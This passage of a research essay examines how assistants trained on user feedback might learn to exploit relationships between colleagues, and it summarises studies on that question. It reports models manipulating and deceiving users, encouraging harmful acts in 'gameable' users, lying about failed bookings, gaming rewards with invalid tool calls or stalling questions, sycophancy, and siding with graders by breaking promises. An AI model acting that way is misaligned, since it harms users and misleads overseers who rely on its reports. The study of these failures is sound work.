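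In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. If a company judges its assistant by total use, an incentive to start quarrels may be present in Ana's firm from the first day. Whether training reveals it depends on the learning method.

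The usual method for language models keeps it mostly hidden. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating each reply to a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example of a rating based on real users. They trained a second model to predict the probability that a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Each of its million training examples contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest message, the reply, and whether the user gave a heart.

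An example built from Ben's conversation would therefore contain his words and his reaction. If Ana's return on Thursday appeared at all, it would be in an example from her own conversation, attached to the reply she got there. Nothing would connect it to the advice that sent her back, so X(Ana, Ben) could not affect the reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, but each heart counts only for one reply.

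Repeated training on a system's own effects might seem to create a tendency to steer people even so. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason to doubt this for models that make predictions. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video, shows them the videos with high predictions, and retrains on the result. Average watch time for a video x is

α f\*(x) + β f(x)

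where f\*(x) is a stable signal, such as the video's quality, f(x) is the platform's current prediction, and α and β measure how strongly each affects watch time. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions replaces f with (α f\* + β f) / (1 + δ). If the size of β is less than 1 + δ, repeating this step leads to

α f\* / (1 + δ − β)

With α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 5, the limit is one third of f\*, so the final predictions rank the videos purely by quality, even though the platform's influence was three times as strong as quality. If the influence differs between videos, the ranking can still be wrong.

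Hardt's result is about a system that fits its predictions to what people do. Predicting how often Ana will return gives a system no reason to make her return, but a reward for her returning does, provided that the reward is credited to the behaviour that brought her back. Hiding the incentive doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the AI and its users want the same thing and the maker retrains on their interactions without deliberately trying alternatives. The system can still settle on a poor outcome, and in some cases it ends up worse than it began.

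### Where pooled results enter

One way to reveal the spillover is to train directly on a team's total. This would be a natural design for a team product, because the firm is the customer. If a maker rewarded replies according to whether the firm renewed its subscription, all three partners would share one result, and the maker could not separate Ana's part of it.

Pooled results can also shape a model after training, when its maker chooses which version to release. OpenAI says it gives a promising version to a small number of users and compares aggregate measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o based on such a test, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users. Choosing between versions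 is a second round of learning, in which the maker keeps habits that do well across the platform even if training never rewarded them in any single reply.

Whether such a test picks up spillovers depends on how the maker assigns people to versions. Suppose a new version sides with whoever is asking, and every user has one partner they quarrel with. When Ben gets the new version, his own use falls by 0.1 and Ana's rises by 0.4, whichever version she has. If the maker assigns each user at random, the spillovers raise average use equally in both groups, so the comparison shows only the direct effect of −0.1 and the maker rejects the version. If the maker assigns whole firms instead, Ana and Ben get the same version because they work at the same firm. The comparison then includes both effects and shows +0.3, so the maker releases the version.

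Han and colleagues randomly assigned individual users to three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Because it assigns users individually, a test like that would largely miss what happens between colleagues. But a maker of team software may well prefer to switch a whole workspace at once, since colleagues who share an assistant would find two versions confusing. Statisticians recommend assigning connected people together to measure the full effect of a change. If the reward counts quarrels as use, however, measuring that effect more fully would favor versions that cause quarrels.

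### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection among learners reveals incentives that ordinary training hides. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every set number of training steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training is the inner loop, and the selection among learners is the outer loop. A maker that trains several versions of an assistant and releases the most successful one is also running an outer loop, slowly and by hand.

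Their two main tests are deliberately tiny, so that a learner that can find the incentive will almost certainly act on it. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all of the other number's variance in the next round. A learner that makes this trade fails the test, because it was supposed to predict well without changing the task.

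The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's reward in the current round but subtracts 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the inner loop to count only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation is the failure here, even though it sounds like the good outcome, because it means the agent is accepting a loss now to change the situation it will face later. Siding with Ben has the same structure, since it loses 0.1 in his conversation and gains 0.4 in Ana's.

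Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed, although the inner loop and the measure of performance were unchanged. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that gives up present reward for future reward, and selection then copies it. Short intervals between rounds of selection also made failure more common because selection happened more often.

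Learners failed even when selection followed every step, which left no longer period for the outer loop to reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was also picking up a correlation, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step and so tends to be in a better situation. They ran further experiments to separate the two explanations. A different outer loop, which rewarded the total over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes produced cooperation with no outer loop at all. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time because it usually repeated its last move, and so mostly compared the payoff for cooperation after cooperation (0) with the payoff for defection after defection (−0.5). This happened only from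 a starting point the researchers arranged. From ordinary starts, the agent always learned to defect.

The Q-learning result suggests that per-conversation training mostly, but not completely, hides the spillover. An assistant that behaves consistently treats Ana today much as it treated Ben yesterday. If taking sides keeps their quarrel going, and people in a quarrel give high ratings to replies that take their side, then side-taking will earn high ratings in the training data partly because earlier side-taking prolonged the quarrel. Nobody has tested whether this happens in a language model.

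Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A recommender system picked the top article for each reader, with the goal of predicting what the reader would click. In the simulation, readers became more interested in the topic of the top article, and each type of reader became more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what readers liked, by changing what they liked, or by driving away the ones who were hard to predict.

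In 20 trials, the researchers compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, applied every ten steps. Population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also changed the readers' interests earlier, faster and by more, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Apparently, only the better recommenders could exploit their effect on readers.

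The experiment shows that adding selection can increase the shift in readers, but the researchers built that shift into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show that real recommenders change real readers. The result also held only under certain settings, such as when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. The simulated readers never meet, so extending the result from individual readers to the relationship between two colleagues is an inference. It relies on the spillover model, in which changing a reader and changing a relationship are both ways for one action to raise reward somewhere else.

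### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It keeps as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy as often as every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when learners are selected. Randomly assigning individual users in a test between versions has a similar effect, because much of the gain from a quarrel goes to whichever version Ana happens to have.

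In the small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time.

In the news simulation it failed. The copies began with identical readers, but the readers changed as different recommenders served them, and the best recommendation in one copy became wrong in another. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and made no significant difference to how fast or how far the readers changed when there was. The assumption that the copies are interchangeable is even less realistic for workplaces, since Ana's firm was never a copy of any other. An assistant that moved between firms every week would also lose most of what makes its memory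 useful. A later section covers training remedies that don't depend on interchangeable users.

### Memory and explicit goals

Stored memory lets the model connect Ana's and Ben's conversations, but it doesn't by itself train the model to exploit that connection. Any tendency to do so must come from earlier training, instructions, or the system's rules for updating its notes. If a system saves notes on which approaches worked and keeps the notes on those that led to more use, it is learning even though its weights stay fixed.

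An explicit goal can give an assistant a reason to change its users' relationships even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Suppose the firm instructs its assistant to keep all three partners active on the shared workspace, and the assistant can plan over several days and read everyone's notes. It could work out from the notes, much as a person would, that Ana visits more when she is annoyed with Ben, which would give it a reason to keep her annoyed. If its goal were instead to help the partners work well together, it might use the same notes to arrange an apology.

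### Whether spillovers are too faint to learn

One objection is that nobody could learn such an effect from real data. Ana's use goes up and down for many reasons, including deadlines, holidays and new clients, and Ben's advice is a minor one. Han and colleagues partly support this objection, warning that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, are much harder to model than reactions to a reply.

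By a rough calculation, the objection holds for a learner that has only this firm's data, which would be unlikely to detect these effects in time to use them. Suppose each partner's result varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant sides with Ben in some weeks and stays neutral in others. Detecting an effect of size e takes about 8v/e² weeks of each kind, where v is the variance of the result. The effect of 0.4 on Ana's own use would take about 50 weeks of each, or two years in all. The effect of 0.3 on the three partners' total, which has three times the variance, would take about 267 weeks of each, or ten years in all.

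But 530 similar firms could supply the same 530 or so weeks of data in one week. A maker with thousands of business customers could detect the average effect quickly by pooling their results. The model would learn only a general habit, such as taking the side of whoever is asking about a partner, but the habit would still affect Ana and Ben.

Recent mathematical work makes both halves of this more precise by measuring a learner's regret, the reward it misses compared with the best policy while it is still finding out what works. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the learner never improves, but if it grows with √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues worked out how regret depends on the number of people d, the largest number of people s who affect any one person's result, and what the learner knows. The table leaves out constants and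 logarithms.

| What the learner has | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Only the sum of everyone's results | at least d√(dT) |
| Each person's result, but no map of who affects whom | at most d(sT)^(2/3) |
| Each person's result, and how many people each person affects | at most ds√T |
| Each person's result and the full network | at most d√(sT) |

The first row applies when there are at least as many rounds as people. A learner with only the sum loses at least √(d/T) per person in each round, so the number of rounds it needs for a given accuracy grows with the population. A company of 900 needs 300 times as many rounds as a company of 3, because each person's effect has to stand out against the noise from all the others. With individual results and the full network, the loss is at most about √(s/T), which depends on how many colleagues affect each person and hardly at all on the size of the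 company. Pooling creates the incentive in the example, but a learner that can use only the pooled number needs many rounds to find it in a large group. The more capable design keeps separate results for each person and aims to maximise their total.

In *Scalable Policy Maximization Under Network Interference* (2026), Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky found that learning becomes much easier when different people respond in similar ways. Earlier methods allowed almost any pattern of spillovers and had trouble with more than about 15 connected people. The researchers assumed that people share the same few response patterns, which let them simulate 1,000 people. Each round then provides up to 1,000 observations of the same quantities, but only one if the results are added up first.

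### How much it helps to know who knows whom

A team assistant usually has a list of members, and its notes may add that Ana and Ben are partners who are arguing about deadlines. A learner without such information has to find the connections by trial and error. In *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (2026), the same three researchers proved that for n people, the regret from finding the connections is at least proportional to n log T, and grows as the spillovers get weaker. A simple method that tests one person at a time has regret that grows with n², because it has to check every possible pair. Knowing the connections in advance therefore saves almost no testing in a firm of three partners, which has three pairs, but can save much more in a company of 1,000, which has 499,500.

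They also simulated outcomes on two real networks, one of loans among 63 households in an Indian village and one of friendships among 121 school students. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that had to discover the network had about 4.5 times as much regret in the village, and 3.8 times as much in the school, as one that was given the network. Both learners kept improving, but one that assumed people had no effect on each other did not, and its regret grew in proportion to time.

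A factor of about four is useful but not decisive. The information about the network also doesn't have to be complete or fully accurate. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with 100 people, a learner that knew only how many others each person affects did nearly as well by the end as one that knew exactly whom. Tests on the networks of 74 Indian villages gave consistent results. In earlier work by Gleich and colleagues, a learner on a network of eight people still did well after the researchers made a fifth of the links wrong. An assistant's patchy notes on who works with whom might therefore be enough.

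For additive spillovers, a learner can do without the map entirely. The effect of an action on the total then comes down to one score per person:

score(j) = direct effect on j + sum of j's effects on everyone else

The score for siding with Ben is again −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. Gleich and colleagues point out that the network affects the total only through these scores. A system could therefore learn that treating Ben a certain way increases its reward, even if it has no record that Ana is the person who comes back or that the two have met. Someone searching its memory would find no plan about their relationship. Wang and colleagues' result for summed rewards implies that this kind of learning is slow in large groups, but the firm has only three people.

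But it is a strong assumption that effects simply add up in a quarrel. Siding with Ben may have little effect if the assistant has calmed Ana down, and a large one if it has sided with her too. In one experiment on eight people, Gleich and colleagues compared a learner that assumed simple addition with one that allowed for such combined effects. When the combined effects were small, the simple learner did somewhat better, with a median regret of 101 against 141. When they were large, its regret was 4,358 against 134. A learner that adds up its effects on Ana and Ben separately could misjudge the cases where it influences them most.

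Memory can help more by showing when a spillover is likely. If only one in ten of Ben's conversations is about Ana, the average effect of the side-taking habit across all of them falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and detecting it takes 100 times as much data. If a record links the conversations about Ana to her later visits, the learner can compare only those conversations and needs only 10 times as much data. This tenfold saving is in addition to anything the learner gains from knowing the network.

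All of these methods assume a learner that deliberately experiments on people, chooses between a few options, and gets a result after each round. Wang and colleagues also assume that one round has no significant effect on the next, whereas a quarrel can last for months. Language model training is less suited to finding spillovers in each of these respects, so the bounds describe what a purpose-built learner could do and don't predict what a chatbot will learn by accident. They also don't apply to a model that plans. A model with Ana's complaint in its context and an instruction to increase use would not need 530 weeks of data to guess the effects of a quarrel, because its training data includes a great deal about how people behave in quarrels.

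## What systems trained on user responses have learned to do

A reward for changing people's behaviour matters only if a system learns to pursue it, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Experiments with simulated users harm no one, but the researchers decide how those users react. Companies that train on real users get real reactions, though few have described what their models learned.

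### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that recommends political articles. It showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned one point for every click, and a click on the last article counted almost as much as a click on the first.

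The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. Each consisted of three probabilities, one for clicking on an article from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, while the "centrist" clicked on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the others. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not the probabilities themselves.

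The researchers added one rule about how users change. Showing a left-wing user a right-wing article made that user more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. The same happened in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists never changed. The rule is a crude version of a finding by Christopher Bail and others that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

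Under this rule, the recommender can gain clicks overall by annoying a user. The strong-left user clicks on right-wing articles 10% of the time and left-wing ones 40% of the time, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose that showing the right-wing article also raises the user's interest in left-wing articles from 40% to 44%. Each later left-wing article then brings 0.04 more expected clicks, so eight of them make up for the loss. In a session of 30 articles, this can work early on, but too few articles remain near the end.

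With left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what sort of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although they got few clicks. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, and by then the user was more partisan. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked. When Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on four users it had not been trained on, the same three phases appeared.

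The manipulative policy earned the recommender surprisingly few extra clicks. A cruder policy, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned about as many. Yet when the researchers retrained the recommender several times, it kept learning the manipulative policy. A system trained to maximise clicks will adopt such a policy for even a small gain, although a company could choose the cruder one and lose almost no clicks.

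The recommender didn't need selection among learners, because its reward covered the whole session. Krueger and colleagues found that incentives of this kind mostly stay hidden from a learner that counts only the current step. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a plain form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. They avoided the neural-network version common in industry because it might have settled on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one would have earned more reward. The experiment therefore shows which policy is best in their small simulation, but it is weaker evidence of what a commercial system would learn. It also can't show that real readers react this way, because the researchers programmed the reaction into the simulated users and let nothing else change their opinions.

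### A chatbot that exploited some users and not others

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a similar experiment with a language model. The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

The researchers used a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, which users seldom do. In each round, the current model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then updated the model's weights using the conversations with especially good or bad ratings before starting the next round. They continued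 until average satisfaction stopped rising. Most conversations had one exchange, and the rest had two. They started from about 128,000 different situations across four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
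| Advice on an action | Doubts about whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that gives away the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the first runs, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Training with KTO produced harmful behaviour within a few rounds, even though the starting model behaved well almost everywhere and KTO explores only through chance variation in the model's replies. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

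But many real users who tell a therapist about a drug problem would rate hard advice higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Background text hinted that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

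Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. When two users had almost identical descriptions except for their character, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in one and advised the other properly. The targeting didn't depend much on the exact cue, and it also appeared when the background text did not call anyone gullible.

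A model can learn to treat gameable users differently even if they make up only 2% of users, as long as it can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose that encouragement earns a reward of +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and that sound advice earns the reverse. A model that treats everyone alike would average −0.96 by encouraging them and +0.96 by giving sound advice, so it would learn to give sound advice. A model that can tell the groups apart can earn +1 from every user by encouraging the gameable ones and giving the others sound advice.

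This matters for memory because a memory store is full of descriptions of people. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves, which limits a model to tricks that work on the average rater. A user's history gives the model much more information about that user. In a shared store, the description can also come from someone else. Ana might mention that Ben never questions what he reads, which is a more candid account of his weaknesses than he would give himself. The experiment didn't include cues supplied by other people, but the model learned to use whatever text distinguished the two groups, so it probably wouldn't matter who wrote the text.

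One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was a filter, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and removed the ones it judged harmful. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model being trained from lying about bookings, but that model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising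 doubts about the weather in New York. The filter was poor at recognising this as harmful, as a customer would be. In therapy conversations and on political questions, the filter recognised the harm and removed much of it, but the model still learned to give plainly harmful replies from the borderline conversations that were left.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity would not have caught most of this. Scores often hardly changed after training, and when 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, so a search of the reasoning for admissions of bad intent would rarely have found any. It also quite often expressed willingness to deceive people for their own benefit.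 The researchers call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

The study's obvious weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. They respond that their conclusion requires only that a small minority of users be exploitable, which is plausible for therapy talk. I would add that the simulation used a tidy sentence about each user's character as the cue. Real histories are messier, so a model learning from them might need more data to make the same distinction.

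### Training on live users

Cursor trains its programming models on real people many times a day. It started with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests daily. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

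0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. People thus accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer useless ones to dismiss, which shows that training on user responses can work as its designers hope.

Composer, Cursor's programming agent, carries out larger pieces of work and has more ways to go wrong. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training loop that takes about five hours. Cursor records how people respond to the current version and converts billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) into rewards. It then updates all the weights and runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. If nothing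 has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. Speed matters because the data should come from the same version that Cursor is training. Even so, the signal is noisy, and each update needs a lot of data.

In a comparison on live users, this training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The measure of how often its edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Whether an edit stays can already depend on more than one person. If Ben and Chloe share code, Chloe can delete an edit the agent made for Ben, even though Ben was happy with it.

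Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. The agent reads files and runs commands by issuing requests in a set format, called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

The other trick was harder to spot because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some clarifying questions are welcome, but the reward never encouraged Composer to stop asking and write the code. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of editing had begun to fall, and changed the reward.

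In both cases the model produced a result that the reward did not count. Per-user credit also does not count harm to a user's colleagues.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, since people trying to finish their work will object. The argument is fair for code, which tends to fail visibly when it is wrong. It is less convincing for personal advice, where the user may be pleased and the person who would object is someone else. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would give a single firm much more influence over its model's weights.

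The best-known case of training on user ratings going wrong is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. It also reported that memory made the problem worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened generally.

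This supports the simulation by Williams and colleagues on two points: real ratings favoured harmful agreement, and the standard tests missed it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also shows how a model could damage relationships as a side effect, because the anger a chatbot fuels in a user is often directed at another person.

### Siding with the grader

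A model that learns to flatter users or break its tool calls has learned a specific behavior. It could instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested for it in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

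Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a good grader rewards what users want, and then a model that serves the grader behaves exactly like one that serves the users. The researchers separated the two by giving the model false beliefs. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the opposite. If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses the compact form, the measure is

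gap = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The opposition between the two preferences is essential. A model that learned only that the grader likes the compact form might guess that users like it too, and use it for their sake. The researchers put the beliefs into training because a capable model might treat a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test.

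They checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to o3. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

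The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in others, the reverse was true. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
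|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The differences are more informative than the levels, because all the documents discussed honesty and may have made the model more honest in general. Training a model to cheat on its tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b.

It is unclear how common this is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the finding about o3, but it is evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

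The variety of the training may partly explain this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

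Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If there are ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward and become stronger on about 1,000 tasks. If there are 1,000 kinds, it can do so on only about ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can become stronger on all 10,000 tasks in either case. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

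A general habit of this kind would matter for Ana and Ben because a model might apply it to quarrels without having been trained on any. A model that had learned to serve its grader on thousands of coding tasks could come to believe that its maker counts how often a team returns, and treat the partners accordingly. This is speculation, since Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and say their results hold only for the situations they tested.

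### From one user to two

These systems exploited one user or one grader at a time, and none of the researchers or companies tested them on relationships between users. The recommender polarised a reader to get more clicks from that reader, and the therapy chatbot got good ratings from the people it had encouraged. To learn to influence Ana through Ben, an assistant would need several things that these systems did not need.

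Ana's reaction would have to count towards the reward for the reply that Ben received, even if she returned two days later from her own account. Composer, by contrast, gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Delays make learning harder even with a single user. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten steps, the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps.

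The assistant would also need a cue that what it tells Ben will affect Ana. A description of one person was enough for the therapy chatbot, but this cue would have to concern two people, such as a note that they are partners and are arguing about deadlines. The assistant would need to have the cue when Ben asked for advice.

People would also have to react consistently enough for training to find a pattern. Both simulations guaranteed this, but real partners may not be so consistent. After a quarrel with Ben, Ana might complain to the assistant, ring a friend, or avoid the firm's software for a week because it reminds her of him.

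Finally, training might produce flattery and nothing more elaborate, because flattering Ana is a quicker and more reliable way to get a good rating from her than sending Ben to upset her. This is probably the best reason to doubt that current methods would produce deliberate meddling. It becomes weaker as developers get better at removing flattery, because blocking one tactic can lead a model to another, as when the booking chatbot turned to dissuasion after a filter stopped it from lying.

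Researchers could test much of this without real users by giving the simulated users partners. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its influence if it would have learned a different policy in a world where its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. To apply this definition to Ana and Ben, researchers could train the assistant twice, once in a simulation where Ben's conversations affect how he treats Ana and once in a simulation where they don't. If the assistant learned to give Ben different advice in the first simulation, it would have learned to use the relationship, regardless of the motives stated in its notes or reasoning.

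## What a model can do when several connected people confide in it

An assistant that had learned to use the relationship between Ana and Ben would still need a way to change it. In most products it can only talk to each of them, usually when they ask. It can't give Ben a different job or raise Ana's pay. Human go-betweens have often had no more power than that, and sociologists have studied for over a century what they can do with it.

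### The third party

In 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote about what changes when a third person joins two others. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* lists three patterns that cannot occur between two people alone. The third person may serve the group as a mediator or arbitrator. He may be the *tertius gaudens*, the third who profits, and use an existing conflict between the others for his own ends. Or he may divide and rule by stirring up the conflict himself.

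Ana and Ben's assistant could fit any of these patterns. It could help them settle their quarrel over the deadlines, leave the quarrel alone while both keep coming back to complain, or make it worse. An assistant has no selfish interests of the kind Simmel had in mind, but if its training rewarded it for how much the two partners used it in total, that reward could have the same effect.

The American sociologist Ronald Burt made the idea more exact with the term "structural hole", which means a gap between people who don't deal with each other directly. Whoever bridges the gap hears news from both sides early and has some control over what passes between them. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt reviewed the evidence and concluded that people gain more from bridging such gaps than from belonging to a close circle, with exceptions. Ana and Ben share an office, so there is no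 gap between them in general, but one opens around any subject they have stopped discussing. This week that subject is Ben's workload, and only the assistant has heard about it from both of them.

A go-between can connect people directly instead of keeping them apart. In 2005 David Obstfeld, who studies organisations, described the *tertius iungens*, the third who joins, who introduces people to each other or helps those who already know each other to work together. AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation*, a summary of the paper, describes a survey of the 440 professional staff in one division of a Detroit car maker, about a third of whom replied. Those who tended to join people were more involved in the division's innovations, and so were those whose contacts mostly knew one another. The survey can't show which came first, since working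 on a new project also gives someone reasons to introduce people. Still, it suggests that a go-between can do well by bringing others together.

Obstfeld also distinguished between people who step back after making an introduction and people who stay on as coordinators, as most team assistants are designed to do.

If Chloe were the go-between in a firm of three, she would find it hard to play Ana and Ben off against each other for long, because she can be in only one conversation at a time, Ben can see her leave Ana's office, and both have a fair idea of what she wants. The assistant can talk to each of them at any hour without the others noticing, and people may not think of software as having a stake in their quarrel. But it knows only what reaches it through the firm's software, so if Ana and Ben make up over lunch, Chloe will probably notice before the assistant does.

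### The means of influence

The assistant can choose which true things each person hears. Suppose that on Monday Ana also said that nobody in the firm handles clients better than Ben. The assistant could tell Ben that she is thinking of moving the largest client, or that she admires how he handles clients, and his mood going into Friday's meeting would depend heavily on which he heard. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

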